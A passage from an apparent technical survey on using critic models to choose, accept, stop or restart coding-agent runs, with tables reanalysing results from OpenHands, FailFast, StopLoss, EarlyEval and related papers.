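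| How the critic was trained | Four Sonnet runs | Four Opus runs | All eight runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark runs only | +3.9 | −8.8 | −12.3 |
| Survival, no rubric | +7.0 | −8.1 | +5.7 |
| Survival and rubric, every line must survive | +3.9 | +2.6 | +15.9 |
| Survival and rubric, half the lines must survive | +1.8 | −1.2 | +14.2 |
| Survival and rubric, predicting the fraction | +1.8 | +0.4 | −12.3 |

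The critic in the last row did slightly better than chance with each model separately but far worse than chance with both together, probably because it tended to score the weaker model's runs higher. If so, the best critic may have gained most of its 15.9 points by scoring the stronger model's runs higher.

The paper doesn't test this explanation, but its numbers are consistent with it. Suppose Opus is the stronger model, the best critic always picks an Opus run, the critic in the last row always picks a Sonnet run, and each critic keeps its small gain within that model. The average success rate on the 148 tasks would then be 73.8 − 2.6 = 71.2% for Opus and 45.6 − 1.8 = 43.8% for Sonnet. The mean of these is 57.5%, close to the 57.9% the paper reports for a random choice.

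If this is right, Opus alone would solve about 77% of all 500 tasks in a single attempt, and using eight attempts and a critic would add less than one percentage point. The estimate is rough because the single-model gains may come from somewhat different sets of tasks. Comparing the critic's choice with a random Opus run would be a simple check.

A critic can favour the stronger model even if its input doesn't name the model behind each run. Opus may test its work more carefully, and a critic that rewards careful testing would tend to choose Opus for a good reason. The critic might also respond to a stylistic habit unrelated to quality. Nebius included the model's name in an earlier critic's input because the training runs came from models with very different success rates, and the name helped the critic allow for this. A developer who does the same should check that the critic still distinguishes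 between runs by the same model.

The results on Opus also show how badly a critic can transfer. A useless critic would score at about chance, so the two that lost more than eight points apparently learned signs of success that predict failure in Opus's runs. For example, a long run might indicate thorough work by one model but trouble for another.

Some of these differences could be due to chance. With 148 tasks or fewer, each model's figure has a standard error of roughly three or four points. The best critic's gains of 3.9 and 2.6 points are therefore hard to distinguish from zero, while the losses of more than eight points probably reflect a real weakness. The rubric seems to have prevented harm on Opus, but there is little evidence that it made the critic good at choosing among Opus's runs.

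*SWE-RM* is a more encouraging example of transfer. When the critic selected among runs from OpenHands-LM-32B, an agent whose runs were not in its training data, the selected runs succeeded on 48.8% of tasks, compared with 44.6% for the best older method. SWE-RM's much larger training set and its mix of models may both have helped.

### Less room with stronger agents

The maximum gain from selection is pass@K minus the success rate of a single attempt. An agent that solves 90% of tasks at the first attempt can't gain more than ten points, even with a perfect critic and unlimited attempts. Ludwig and colleagues tested how this works out in practice with three sizes of their SWE-Hero agent. They made 32 attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task and tried four open critics. The table gives the result of the best critic for each agent:

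| Agent | Single attempt | At least one of 32 | Selected run | Gain | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Hero-7B | 50.0% | 76.0% | 57.9% | 7.9 points | 30% |
| SWE-Hero-14B | 57.4% | 78.4% | 62.6% | 5.2 points | 25% |
| SWE-Hero-32B | 60.1% | 79.8% | 64.6% | 4.5 points | 23% |

The possible gain fell by about a quarter from the smallest agent to the largest, from 26.0 to 19.7 points, while the actual gain fell by more than 40%, so the critics captured a smaller share of the possible gain. One explanation is that a stronger agent makes fewer obvious mistakes, so its failures look more like successes. Three agents from one family are too few to establish this, but the results are a reason not to assume that a critic will help as much once the agent improves.

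No single critic was best for all three agents. R2E-Gym's critic was best for the middle agent, which has 14 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter critic from the SWE-Lego project was best for the largest. The SWE-Lego critic tied with its 30-billion-parameter version on the smallest agent. A bigger critic was therefore not reliably better. Choosing the best of four critics after seeing the results slightly inflates the gains in the table. A developer who had chosen the OpenHands critic in advance would have gained 2.9 points with the smallest agent, 4.6 with the middle one and 3.7 with the largest.

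Selection has even less room to improve the scores of many newer models on this benchmark. Ludwig and colleagues list MiniMax-M2.5, an open model released in February 2026, at 80.2% for a single attempt. Selection could add at most 19.8 points to that score, and OpenAI's audit implies about 16% of the tasks are flawed. Selection is likely to be more useful on harder tasks that the agent solves only occasionally.

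Those are also the tasks on which the critic needs to be most accurate. If an agent succeeds on one attempt in 20, eight attempts will include a success about a third of the time. When they do, the critic usually has to rank one good run above seven bad ones.

### Computer-use agents

Best-of-K selection also works for agents that operate a computer through its screen, although the main result here comes from a prompted model rather than a trained critic. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes VAGEN, which uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check whether an agent has finished its task. The model starts with the last screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. If these aren't enough to decide, it looks at earlier screenshots, and then runs commands or operates the interface itself. It returns a verdict of success or failure and a confidence level of low, medium or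 high.

To choose among several attempts, the software picks the run that the model most confidently judges a success. If the model judges every run a failure, the software picks one at random. With five attempts, this method worked as well as the competing judges did with eight.

A yes-or-no verdict limits how much extra attempts can help. Suppose the judge accepts a share r of successful runs and a share f of failed ones. If the developer picks at random among the accepted runs, the success rate on a task can't rise above

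r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

however many attempts the agent makes, provided that r is larger than f. When people rather than test scripts decided which runs of a weak agent had succeeded, VAGEN accepted 90% of the successes and, as its other scores imply, about 5% of the failures. For a task that the agent solves half the time, the limit is about 95%. For a task that it solves one time in 20, the limit is about 48%, because failures are so common that they make up half of the accepted runs. Confidence levels can raise these limits if the judge is more often right when it is more confident.

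SWR's verdicts are nearly as coarse. The figures in its paper imply that it accepts about 77% of successes and 27% of failures. On a task the agent completes half the time, those false acceptances limit the success rate of the chosen attempt to 74%, however many attempts the agent makes.

Repeated attempts are also harder to arrange for these agents. A coding agent can make eight attempts in eight copies of a repository, and the developer can throw seven away. But one example in Cui and colleagues is a request to buy a book, and eight real attempts at that could produce eight orders. Even a good critic would only identify which order was correct. The developer would have to run the attempts in a simulated shop, or stop each one before payment and let the critic choose which to complete.

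## Accepting an attempt without running the rest

Best-of-K selection pays for all K attempts even when the first one is right. An accept rule avoids this by making attempts one at a time. The developer sets a threshold, such as 0.5, and a maximum number of attempts, and the software does the following:

1. Run the agent on the task in a fresh copy of the repository.
2. Score the finished run with the critic.
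3. If the score reaches the threshold, submit the patch and stop.
4. If it doesn't, set the patch aside and start again.
5. If the maximum is reached and no attempt has passed, use a fallback, such as submitting the highest-scoring attempt or handing the task to a person.

Wang and colleagues call this early stopping. The rule ends the series of attempts after a completed run, whereas an abort rule stops a run midway.

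### Attempts against quality

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the critic accepts a share a of good runs and a share b of bad ones. An attempt is good and accepted with probability pa, and bad and accepted with probability (1 − p)b. The chance that any given attempt ends the series is therefore

s = pa + (1 − p)b

With no maximum, the average number of attempts is 1/s, just as a die takes six rolls on average to show a six. The accepted run is good with probability pa/s. This matches the limit for yes-or-no judges in the previous section, because picking the first accepted run is the same as picking an accepted run at random.

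A higher threshold lowers both a and b. With a useful critic, b falls faster, so quality rises along with the number of attempts. The acceptance rates in this example are invented, for an agent that succeeds half the time:

| Threshold | Good runs accepted | Bad runs accepted | Average attempts | Accepted work that succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 95% | 50% | 1.4 | 66% |
| Medium | 80% | 20% | 2.0 | 80% |
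| Strict | 40% | 4% | 4.5 | 91% |

Plotting a against b for every possible threshold gives the ROC curve, and AUC is the area under it. The curve is concave if runs with higher scores are always more likely to be good. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the curve is concave, the accept rule does at least as well on a given task as best-of-K selection with the same average number of attempts. For example, suppose the critic is perfect and the agent succeeds half the time. Choosing the better of two attempts then solves the task 75% of the time. The accept rule also averages two attempts but always ends with a success, because it makes extra attempts only after failures.

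In the experiments on maths problems, the accept rule did better at small budgets, but the advantage disappeared at larger ones. The rule can also take longer, because its attempts have to run one after another, while eight attempts run in parallel take only as long as the slowest one.

### When no attempt passes

With a maximum of K attempts, the chance that none passes is (1 − s)^K. This can make a strict threshold worse than a lenient one. For the same invented critic and a maximum of four attempts:

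| Threshold | No attempt passes | Tasks solved if nothing is submitted | Tasks solved if a random rejected run is submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 1% | 65% | 65% |
| Medium | 6% | 75% | 76% |
| Strict | 37% | 57% | 71% |

If every run is rejected, submitting the highest-scoring one would normally do better than picking one at random. With this fallback, an accept rule whose threshold no run can reach is equivalent to best-of-K selection.

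*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) used stored runs by R2E-Gym's agent on SWE-bench Verified to measure the effect of rejecting a patch when there is no other attempt to submit. With one attempt per task, submitting only patches that the critic scored at least 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the critic rejected almost a quarter of the correct patches. The best policy was to ignore the critic with one attempt, use a lenient threshold with two, and use a stricter threshold with four or more.

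Submitting nothing can still be the right choice if a bad patch does harm. The case for it gets stronger with each rejection, because a larger share of the remaining tasks is hard. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with a 10% rate. With the medium threshold, 80% of the patches accepted on the first attempt are correct. This falls to 64% on the second attempt, 48% on the third and 34% on the fifth. If a bad patch does as much harm as a good one does good, the developer should give up after two rejections, even if further attempts are free.

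Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern on short Python problems. They accepted the first program to pass a benchmark's ordinary tests, then checked it with a much larger set of tests. When they penalized wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for some weak models it was zero. If a stronger model's success rate in a single attempt exceeds the weaker model's pa/s, the weaker model can't match it with any number of retries.

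### The OpenHands result

Wang and colleagues tested the accept rule on the same eight runs per task, from two models, that they used for best-of-eight selection. They set the threshold at 0.5, allowed up to eight attempts, and averaged the results over 100 random orders of the runs. On the 148 tasks with mixed outcomes, they report that their best critic did 17.7 points better than a random choice, using 1.35 attempts on average.

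They describe this as an 83% reduction in compute, which is correct relative to always making eight attempts, as best-of-eight selection requires. But the baseline for the 17.7 points is a random choice, which needs only one attempt, and the rule used 35% more attempts than that.

The gain is also surprisingly large. A random choice succeeds on 57.9% of these tasks, so the rule would have to succeed on 75.6%. At 1.35 attempts per task, 100 tasks take 135 attempts, of which about 78 should be good and 57 bad. If about 76 tasks end with a good attempt and 24 with a bad one, the critic must have accepted 97% of the good attempts and 43% of the bad ones. A concave ROC curve through that point has an AUC of at least (1 + 0.97 − 0.43)/2, or 0.77, but the paper reports 0.62.

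The results for the other critics are stranger still. The fourth column adds the reported gain to 57.9%:

| How the critic was trained | Best of eight | Reported gain from accept rule | Implied success rate | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark runs only | 45.6% | +12.9 | 70.8% | 5.12 |
| Merge, no rubric | 57.1% | +13.7 | 71.6% | 4.13 |
| Merge and rubric | 72.1% | +18.4 | 76.3% | 1.44 |
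| Survival, no rubric | 63.6% | +19.1 | 77.0% | 1.76 |
| Survival and rubric, every line must survive | 73.8% | +17.7 | 75.6% | 1.35 |
| Survival and rubric, half the lines must survive | 72.1% | +18.4 | 76.3% | 1.48 |
| Survival and rubric, predicting the fraction | 45.6% | +12.8 | 70.7% | 4.80 |

Every critic appears to do better with the accept rule than by choosing among all eight runs. When at least one run passes the threshold, best-of-eight selection takes the highest-scoring run, while the accept rule takes any run that passed. The accept rule can do better on those tasks only if the highest scores are less reliable than scores that just pass. Failed runs that the critic scored too highly could explain a gap of two points, but they don't explain well how a critic could do 12.3 points worse than random with best-of-eight selection and 12.9 points better than random with the accept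 rule.

The success rates may have been calculated over all 500 tasks but compared with the random baseline for the 148, which would explain most of this. A random choice appears to succeed on 73.2% of all 500 tasks. Three of the implied success rates fall below that, and they belong to the three critics that also did worse than random at best-of-eight selection.

On this reading, the best critic gains 75.6 − 73.2 = 2.4 points, or 12 tasks in 500. Its score of 75.6% no longer beats best-of-eight selection, which reached 77.8% on what seems to be the same set. The required AUC falls to at least 0.55, which is compatible with 0.62. The rule might not beat a single attempt by Opus, the stronger model, which solves about 77% of the 500 tasks by the previous section's rough estimate.

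This explanation is still a guess. Both the paper and OpenHands' summary attribute the 17.7 points to the 148 tasks. The code that might confirm or rule out the explanation doesn't seem to be public. The OpenHands page for the critic describes the accompanying repository as "definitions & prompts" and doesn't mention code for this test.

Some details remain unexplained even if the guess is right. The survival critic without the rubric would still do better with the accept rule (77.0%) than with best-of-eight selection (74.8%), although failed runs that it rated too highly could explain that. The AUC may also come from a different set of runs. All seven critics have a precision of about 0.69 and accept at least 98% of the successes, as a critic would if it accepted nearly every run in a set where 69% succeed. That success rate matches neither the 148 tasks nor the full 500.

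The paper also doesn't specify what the rule submits when no run passes, which must have happened often for some critics. If exactly one of eight runs is acceptable, finding it in random order takes 4.5 attempts on average. The benchmark-only critic averaged 5.12 attempts, so at least 18% of its tasks had no acceptable run. Until someone repeats the test, a developer should expect a gain of a few points from this critic, not 17.7.

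### Setting and rechecking the threshold

If every score drops by the same amount, selection still works but a fixed threshold may not, as with the halved scores in the opening section. The same threshold can also lead to very different numbers of attempts with different critics. At a threshold of 0.5, Wang and colleagues' best critic accepted a run after 1.35 attempts on average, while the benchmark-only critic took more than five.

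A critic's scores can shift when the agent changes. Iyengar used 19 reward models to compare answers to maths problems from two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. With the same threshold for both Llama models, 16 of the 19 reward models accepted wrong answers from the larger one more often. Iyengar then set a separate threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed. Only 9 of the 19 then accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often, about as many as expected by chance. A developer who switches to a stronger agent may therefore be able to keep the critic and change only the threshold.

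To set a threshold, the developer needs to run a pilot, attempting each of a sample of tasks several times and recording which runs succeed. The developer can then shuffle the stored runs, apply the rule with the intended maximum and fallback, and record the success rate and number of attempts at each threshold. The developer should check the chosen threshold on a separate set of tasks, because the best of many thresholds will look a little better than it is on the data used to find it.

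Replaying the runs task by task is safer than putting overall averages into the formulas, because a critic may be more lenient on easy tasks. In Iyengar's test on SWE-bench Verified, a method that assumed the same acceptance rate for correct patches on every task chose thresholds that lost 2.4 points on average compared with the best choice in hindsight. A method that also let this rate vary by task and accounted for its link with difficulty lost 0.3 points. Always using a threshold of 0.5 lost 2.6 points.

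The best threshold also depends on prices. Suppose a correct patch is worth $10, a wrong one does no harm, and the developer makes up to four attempts with the invented critic, submitting nothing if all are rejected. If each attempt costs $1, the developer earns about $5.60 per task with the medium threshold and $5.10 with the lenient one. If each attempt costs $3, the developer earns $2.40 with the lenient threshold and $1.90 with the medium one. A developer with a fixed total budget can also use the savings from easy tasks to make extra attempts at the others. In Iyengar's simulation on programming-contest problems, this raised the success rate by about half a percentage point.

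After deployment, a sudden fall in the share of first attempts that the critic accepts is a useful warning sign, and tracking this share requires no labels. A fall could mean that the scores have shifted, the tasks have become harder or the agent has got worse. Telling these apart requires checking a random sample of runs, including rejected ones, because accepted runs alone don't show how many good patches the critic rejects. Formal guarantees on the error rate require further assumptions, which a later section covers.

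### Repeated refinement in OpenHands

OpenHands' tools instead use a threshold to decide when to ask the agent to improve its existing work, rather than start again. OpenHands' *Critic (Experimental)* describes the command-line version, which is off by default. It requests another round if the predicted chance of success is below 60%, or if the critic gives any fault a probability above 75%. The agent receives the score, the likely faults, such as "Insufficient Testing (82%)", and an instruction to check each requirement. The loop ends when the work passes or reaches a default limit of three rounds.

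According to OpenHands' *Critic* guide, Agent Canvas, another OpenHands interface, has the same default score threshold and maximum. Scoring and default models may change, the guide adds, so it is worth rechecking any threshold. OpenHands' *Iterative Refinement with Critic Model Example*, a programming example, raises the threshold to 70% and uses a weaker model to make several rounds more likely.

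The formulas for independent attempts don't apply to this loop, because each round starts from the previous patch. The agent can keep what works and add a missing test, which often takes less work than a new attempt. But it can also carry over a misunderstanding of the task that a fresh attempt might have avoided. The 1.35-attempt result came from separate runs, so it provides no evidence about refinement, and OpenHands' guides give no success rates for it.

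The trigger for specific faults is especially questionable because Wang and colleagues found almost no link between too little testing and failure in real use. Asking for more tests may still be worthwhile for other reasons, but an extra round for every flag about too little testing could use a lot of tokens without getting more code merged. A developer could check this by recording outcomes with the fault trigger on and off.

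## Stopping or correcting a run before it ends

An accept rule can save whole attempts, but it lets every failed run continue to its last step. An abort rule ends a run midway when a critic predicts failure. This could save a lot of compute, because failed runs tend to be longer than successful ones, and the last steps use the most compute since the agent rereads its growing history at every step. A critic can also advise the agent while the run continues. Papers often use the term "monitor" for a critic that follows a run in progress. A later section covers how abort rules can also shorten reinforcement learning.

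### Judging unfinished work

A critic that judges a run midway doesn't have the final patch or the last test results, which a critic of finished runs can examine. It also has to predict what the agent will do next, because an agent that has just broken the code may be about to repair it. The training labels are also less informative than those for finished runs. Developers usually label every part of a run with its final outcome, so if the agent makes its fatal mistake on step 21, the twenty sensible steps before it count as examples of failure.

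A monitor can also raise a false alarm at every check, so the risk grows over a run. If it checks each good run ten times, with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm each time, it stops about 10% of them. Developers therefore have to set the threshold using the false-alarm rate per run, not per check.

When a critic underrates a finished run, the patch still exists, and the developer can submit it if nothing better turns up. A false alarm in the middle of a run leaves no finished patch, and the tokens already spent are wasted. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, work out when an abort rule pays for itself. Let g be the share of the agent's running cost that stopping avoids, m the cost of monitoring as a share of the same total, and f the share of successful runs that the monitor stops. Then

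cost per solved task with monitoring / cost without = (1 − g + m) / (1 − f)

A monitor lowers the cost per solved task when the share of cost it avoids (g) is greater than the share it adds (m) plus the share of good runs it stops (f). For example, a monitor that avoids 20% of the cost, adds 1% and stops 5% of the good runs lowers the cost per solved task by 15%, but the saving disappears if it stops 20% of the good runs.

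When runs are judged by cost per solved task, the only loss from abandoning a task is the tokens already spent on it. That makes the measure reasonable for a developer with a long queue of interchangeable tasks, but poor for somebody who needs a particular bug fixed.

### FailFast

*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) builds a monitor called FailFast from a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. To collect data, the researchers ran the open model Qwen3.6-27B 11 times on each SWE-bench Verified task, with at most 100 steps per attempt. They used 350 tasks for training, 50 for validation and 100 for testing.

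At each step, the monitor reads the issue, the agent's last eight steps and the latest step that produced a patch, shortened to about 4,000 tokens. It learned from three signals:

1. The final outcome of the run.
2. The progress of the patch. The researchers replayed the agent's commands, extracted the patch as it stood at each stage, and measured how many of the tests that a correct fix should turn from failing to passing already passed.
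3. Pairs of runs on the same task, one successful and one failed, compared at about the same stage. The monitor learned to score the successful one higher.

During a run, FailFast uses a small formula to combine the predicted outcome, the estimated progress and the step number into a probability of failure. It ignores the first 20 steps. After that, it stops the run once it has raised a set number of alarms, either in total or in a row. The researchers chose these settings to catch as many failures as possible while stopping no more than a chosen share of successful runs. They tuned the settings on the test runs, but the results were nearly the same when they used separate tasks for tuning and testing.

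The test covered five runs on each of the 100 held-out tasks. Without a monitor, 333 of the 500 runs succeeded and 167 failed. The paper's percentages imply these counts:

| Rule | False-alarm budget | Failures stopped | Successes stopped | Tokens saved | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FailFast | 5% | 51 | 16 | 20.4% | −16% |
| AgentStop, adapted | 5% | 35 | 16 | 12.5% | −8% |
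| Run length alone | 5% | 33 | 16 | 11.4% | −7% |
| FailFast | 25% | 114 | 80 | 49.0% | −33% |

With the 5% budget, FailFast lowered the success rate from 66.6% to 63.4%. With the 25% budget, it halved token use but lowered the success rate to 50.6%.

The same monitor worked on three policies it had not seen in training, with new thresholds but no retraining. With the 5% budget, it saved 15.7% of tokens for Qwen3.5-9B, 14.6% for Gemma4-31B and 16.0% for the closed model Gemini 3 Flash. The rule based on run length, a simple step counter, saved 10.9%, 10.0% and 12.0%. Across all four policies, the step counter saved 56% to 75% as many tokens as FailFast, so a developer should try one first.

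Running FailFast adds at most 0.6% to the agent's computation. Making FailFast larger didn't help. With a 10% budget, the 0.6-billion-parameter version caught 45.5% of Qwen3.6-27B's failures, and a 4-billion-parameter version caught 41.3%.

### AgentStop and StopLoss

AgentStop, the competitor in the table, monitors runs with decision trees instead of a language model. Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues (*AgentStop*, 2026) designed it for agents that run on a laptop, where one ten-minute coding task repeatedly pushed the graphics processor above 40 watts and heated it to nearly 95°C. For each step, the trees use the ten lowest probabilities the agent's model gave to tokens it wrote, the number of tokens, and the overlap with the previous step. Low probabilities suggest that the model was unsure, and high overlap suggests a loop.

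The original AgentStop checks each run only once, after a step chosen in advance. Pham and colleagues report that it cut the energy spent on failed runs by 15–20% and lost under 5% of successes. If failed runs use half of all the energy, the total saving is only 8–10%. Wang, Lyu and colleagues improved AgentStop for their comparison by having it check throughout the run. They couldn't test it on Gemini 3 Flash because AgentStop needs token probabilities, which are often unavailable for closed models.

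StopLoss uses much larger monitors. Its main version averages the scores of five 7-billion-parameter models. Each reads the step number and the last three actions with their outputs, but not the issue. The first check comes at step 5, with another every three steps. Liang and colleagues trained the models on about 4,900 SWE-rebench tasks and set the threshold so that it would stop at most 5% of the successful runs in a calibration set. The results on SWE-bench Verified and a Python subset of SWE-bench Pro varied widely:

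| Benchmark and agent's model | Failures stopped | Successes stopped | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.0% | 1.0% | −4.5% |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | +0.2% |
| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5% | 27.8% | −24.2% |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.8% | 8.4% | −30.6% |

On Verified, StopLoss stopped few runs. It stopped six of Luna's 119 failed runs and none of Sonnet's 99. On Pro, it stopped 40 of Luna's 144 successful runs, more than five times the intended rate. The cost per solved task fell by a quarter, but the share of tasks solved fell from 68% to 49%.

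Luna's threshold was the same on both benchmarks, and the monitor ranked runs about equally well on them. Liang and colleagues suggest that longer runs on Pro gave the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm, but a shift in the scores probably mattered more. The median successful run took 16 steps on Pro and 13 on Verified, a difference of about one check at most. Either way, a developer has to set the threshold again using successful runs from the new kind of work.

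StopLoss was much cheaper than an LLM judge. Luna's 425 runs on Verified cost $28.44, and monitoring them cost $0.44 with StopLoss and $33.20 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 was the most accurate monitor of Sonnet's runs on Verified and avoided 16% of their cost, but its checks added 45%. On Pro, where each run costs more, the same judge lowered the cost per solved task by 26.5%. It also caught more of Sonnet's failures than StopLoss did and stopped fewer runs that would have succeeded, so some developers would reasonably prefer it there.

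### Stopping benchmark runs

False alarms do less harm when a developer only wants to measure an agent. Nobody needs the patch, so a wrong prediction makes only one entry in the results table wrong. The critic can also stop runs that are likely to succeed. In one example from *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the agent made its only change to the source code at step 23 and kept testing until step 45. The change was correct, so the last 22 steps did not affect the result.

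EarlyEval uses two sets of decision trees, one to predict success and the other failure. Both learn from other agents' runs on the same benchmark. Their inputs include counts of edits and tests, error messages, the text of the run and, where available, its overlap with the official fix. When either prediction passes a confidence threshold, EarlyEval stops the run and records the predicted outcome.

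On SWE-bench Verified, with a threshold of 95%, EarlyEval stopped 35% of runs, predicted 95% of their outcomes correctly and saved 26% of all steps. Agents' success rates changed by 1.1 percentage points on average, and the ranking of 16 agents stayed almost the same. Shi and colleagues report that EarlyEval saved 13–26% of steps across three benchmarks and that 89–97% of its predictions were correct.

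The EarlyEval paper recommends its method for repeated tests during development, not for final leaderboard scores. Even in development, its errors can favour some agents. On the command-line benchmark TerminalBench, predictions of success were unreliable, so the ranking used only predictions of failure. Errors can then only lower a score, and agents with more successes can lose more points. When the test excluded the agent's own model from training, agents lost 2.0 points on average, but two of the top three lost 3.6 and 4.6. Losses of this size could hide an improvement of two or three points, so a developer who expects one that small would do better to let the runs finish.

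### Hard tasks or failing runs?

A monitor can predict failure well by detecting which tasks are hard, without detecting anything wrong with the run itself. The imaginary critic in the section on choosing among attempts had an AUC of 0.90 for this reason alone, and it couldn't distinguish between attempts at the same task. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, tested whether real monitors have the same weakness.

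In the collections the researchers studied, under 0.1% of the pairs that ordinary AUC compares came from the same model attempting the same task. They therefore calculated a second AUC from those pairs alone. These are the results for runs by three Llama 3 models on coding tasks:

| What the predictor uses | Ordinary AUC | Same-task AUC |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
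| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Past failure rate on the task, ignoring the run | 0.945 | 0.500 |

The same-task signal grows as a run goes on, but it seems to fade as agents get stronger. For runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B, a stronger model than the Llamas, same-task AUC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 through the first 20 turns. In a collection of runs by 17 models, it was 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. The predictors in EarlyEval did no better on the Qwen runs. Before the agent had acted, their ordinary AUC reached 0.72, but their same-task AUC was exactly 0.50. Same-task AUC was still below 0.58 at the end of the run.

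One remedy is to train the monitor on pairs of runs from the same task, so that recognising a hard task doesn't help it. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tried this on the Llama runs and reached 0.526 after one turn, compared with 0.509 from ordinary training. The result rose to 0.535 after three turns and 0.547 after five. The early steps apparently contain little information about which attempt will fail, so a better training method can't help much.

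They also estimated how accurate a monitor would have to be. In a simulation with 250 tasks and a fixed number of tokens, a scheduler chose which task to attempt next based on another model's success rates. A monitor that could stop runs after five turns increased the number of tasks solved only if its same-task AUC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. Real monitors scored 0.50–0.55 after five turns. The comparison is demanding because the scheduler already avoids hard tasks and can return to easier ones, which a developer with one bug to fix cannot do.

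FailFast should be less vulnerable to this objection because it waits 20 steps, trains on same-task pairs and learns from the progress of the patch. But Wang, Lyu and colleagues don't report a same-task AUC, and one of their experiments suggests the problem remains. With false alarms limited to 15%, FailFast caught 58.1% of Qwen3.6-27B's failures. A version without access to the agent's recent steps still caught 44.9%, and the rule based on run length caught 40.7%.

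### Restarting with the old edits

The restart experiments in the FailFast paper provide better evidence on this question. An aborted run may contain a partial or even complete fix, and the paper's second system, RestartSmart, tries to save it. After the alarm, the agent continues until it has finished its next edit and gone five steps without another. RestartSmart then saves its changes and starts a new run on a clean copy of the repository. The new run has no record of the earlier conversation, but the agent gets a command that can display, apply or remove the old edits. Its instructions say that these edits may be wrong and that it should reproduce the bug first. The researchers had found that written summaries of the failed attempt tended to lead the agent back to the same reasoning.

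With a 25% false-alarm budget, RestartSmart raised Qwen3.6-27B's success rate from 66.6% to 71.8%, while a plain restart after the same alarms raised it only to 66.8%. FailFast had stopped 194 of the 500 runs, of which 114 would have failed and 80 would have succeeded. RestartSmart turned 33 of the 114 failures into successes and lost 7 of the 80 successes, for a net gain of 26. The plain restart gained 23 and lost 22. RestartSmart therefore finished 25 successes ahead of the plain restart, and 15 of those came from losing fewer of the runs that FailFast had stopped by mistake.

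RestartSmart used 43.8% more tokens than running each task once, even after the savings from stopping early, and the plain restart used 18.2% more. Wang, Lyu and colleagues didn't test whether an accept rule, which lets each run finish and retries only those with low scores, would have helped more with the same number of tokens. For the other two open models, RestartSmart added 3.0 to 4.0 points and the plain restart 1.4 to 2.6. The difference between the two methods was not statistically significant for either model alone.

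The plain restarts can help to show what FailFast detects. If an alarm means that this particular attempt has gone wrong, a fresh attempt at the same task should do clearly better than letting the old one continue. The researchers knew how each stopped run would have ended, because they had recorded all of them in full. The paper's figures imply these success rates:

| Agent | False-alarm budget | Runs stopped | Success if the run had continued | Success after a plain restart |
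|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10% | 167 | 14% | 22% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25% | 239 | 25% | 28% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 10% | 109 | 30% | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 25% | 194 | 41% | 42% |
| Gemma4-31B | 10% | 109 | 28% | 37% |
| Gemma4-31B | 25% | 203 | 38% | 41% |

Starting the stopped runs over would have helped only slightly. When FailFast stopped Qwen3.6-27B under the 10% budget, the stopped runs would have succeeded 30% of the time, and fresh attempts at the same tasks succeeded 33% of the time. The agent normally solves 67% of tasks, so about 34 points of the 37-point drop came from the difficulty of the tasks and only about 3 from anything particular to the run. For the weaker Qwen3.5-9B, the run accounted for about 8 points of a 34-point drop.

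These estimates are rough, because each row could be off by several points through chance and the fresh attempts had the advantage of a full 100 steps. But they agree with Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' finding that monitors mostly recognise hard tasks, especially when the agent is strong.

FailFast still saves tokens when it stops work on a hard task, but a developer who can identify hard tasks from the issue alone could skip them, or send them to a stronger model, before starting a run. Restarting, by contrast, helps only if the monitor can tell a bad attempt from a good one or the new run can use the old work.

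### Interrupting with a warning

A monitor could warn the agent instead of stopping it, so that the run isn't lost. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested two simple interventions in *The Intervention Paradox*. When their critic predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning that failure was likely. It could intervene up to three times per run.

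The critic had an AUC of 0.94, but the interventions usually did harm. MiniMax-M2.1's success rate on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several documents, fell from 64% to 35–39%. On 30 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, it fell from 47% to 12–17%. GLM-4.7 lost at most four percentage points on HotPotQA. The only statistically significant gain was on simulated household tasks, where Qwen-3-8B's success rate rose from 5.8% to 8.6%.

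Suppose the agent normally fails on a share p of tasks, the intervention rescues a share r of those, and it breaks a share d of the tasks that would have succeeded. The change in the success rate is

p × r − (1 − p) × d

which is positive when p is greater than d / (r + d). In a pilot on 50 household tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so intervention would help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. It failed 89% of the time.

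This formula only counts changes in outcome, and it applies to any change to an agent. Some tasks succeed on one run and fail on another even without an intervention, which raises both r and d. The pilot's estimate of d appears to be based on only 16 successful runs. The formula is most useful as a reminder to try an intervention on a small scale first.

The task-difficulty objection may explain why such an accurate critic was so unhelpful. Vasudev and colleagues calculated its AUC by pooling steps from only 21 test tasks. The critic may have learned mainly which tasks were hard, and warning an agent that its task is hard doesn't tell it what to do differently.

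### Advice about what to change

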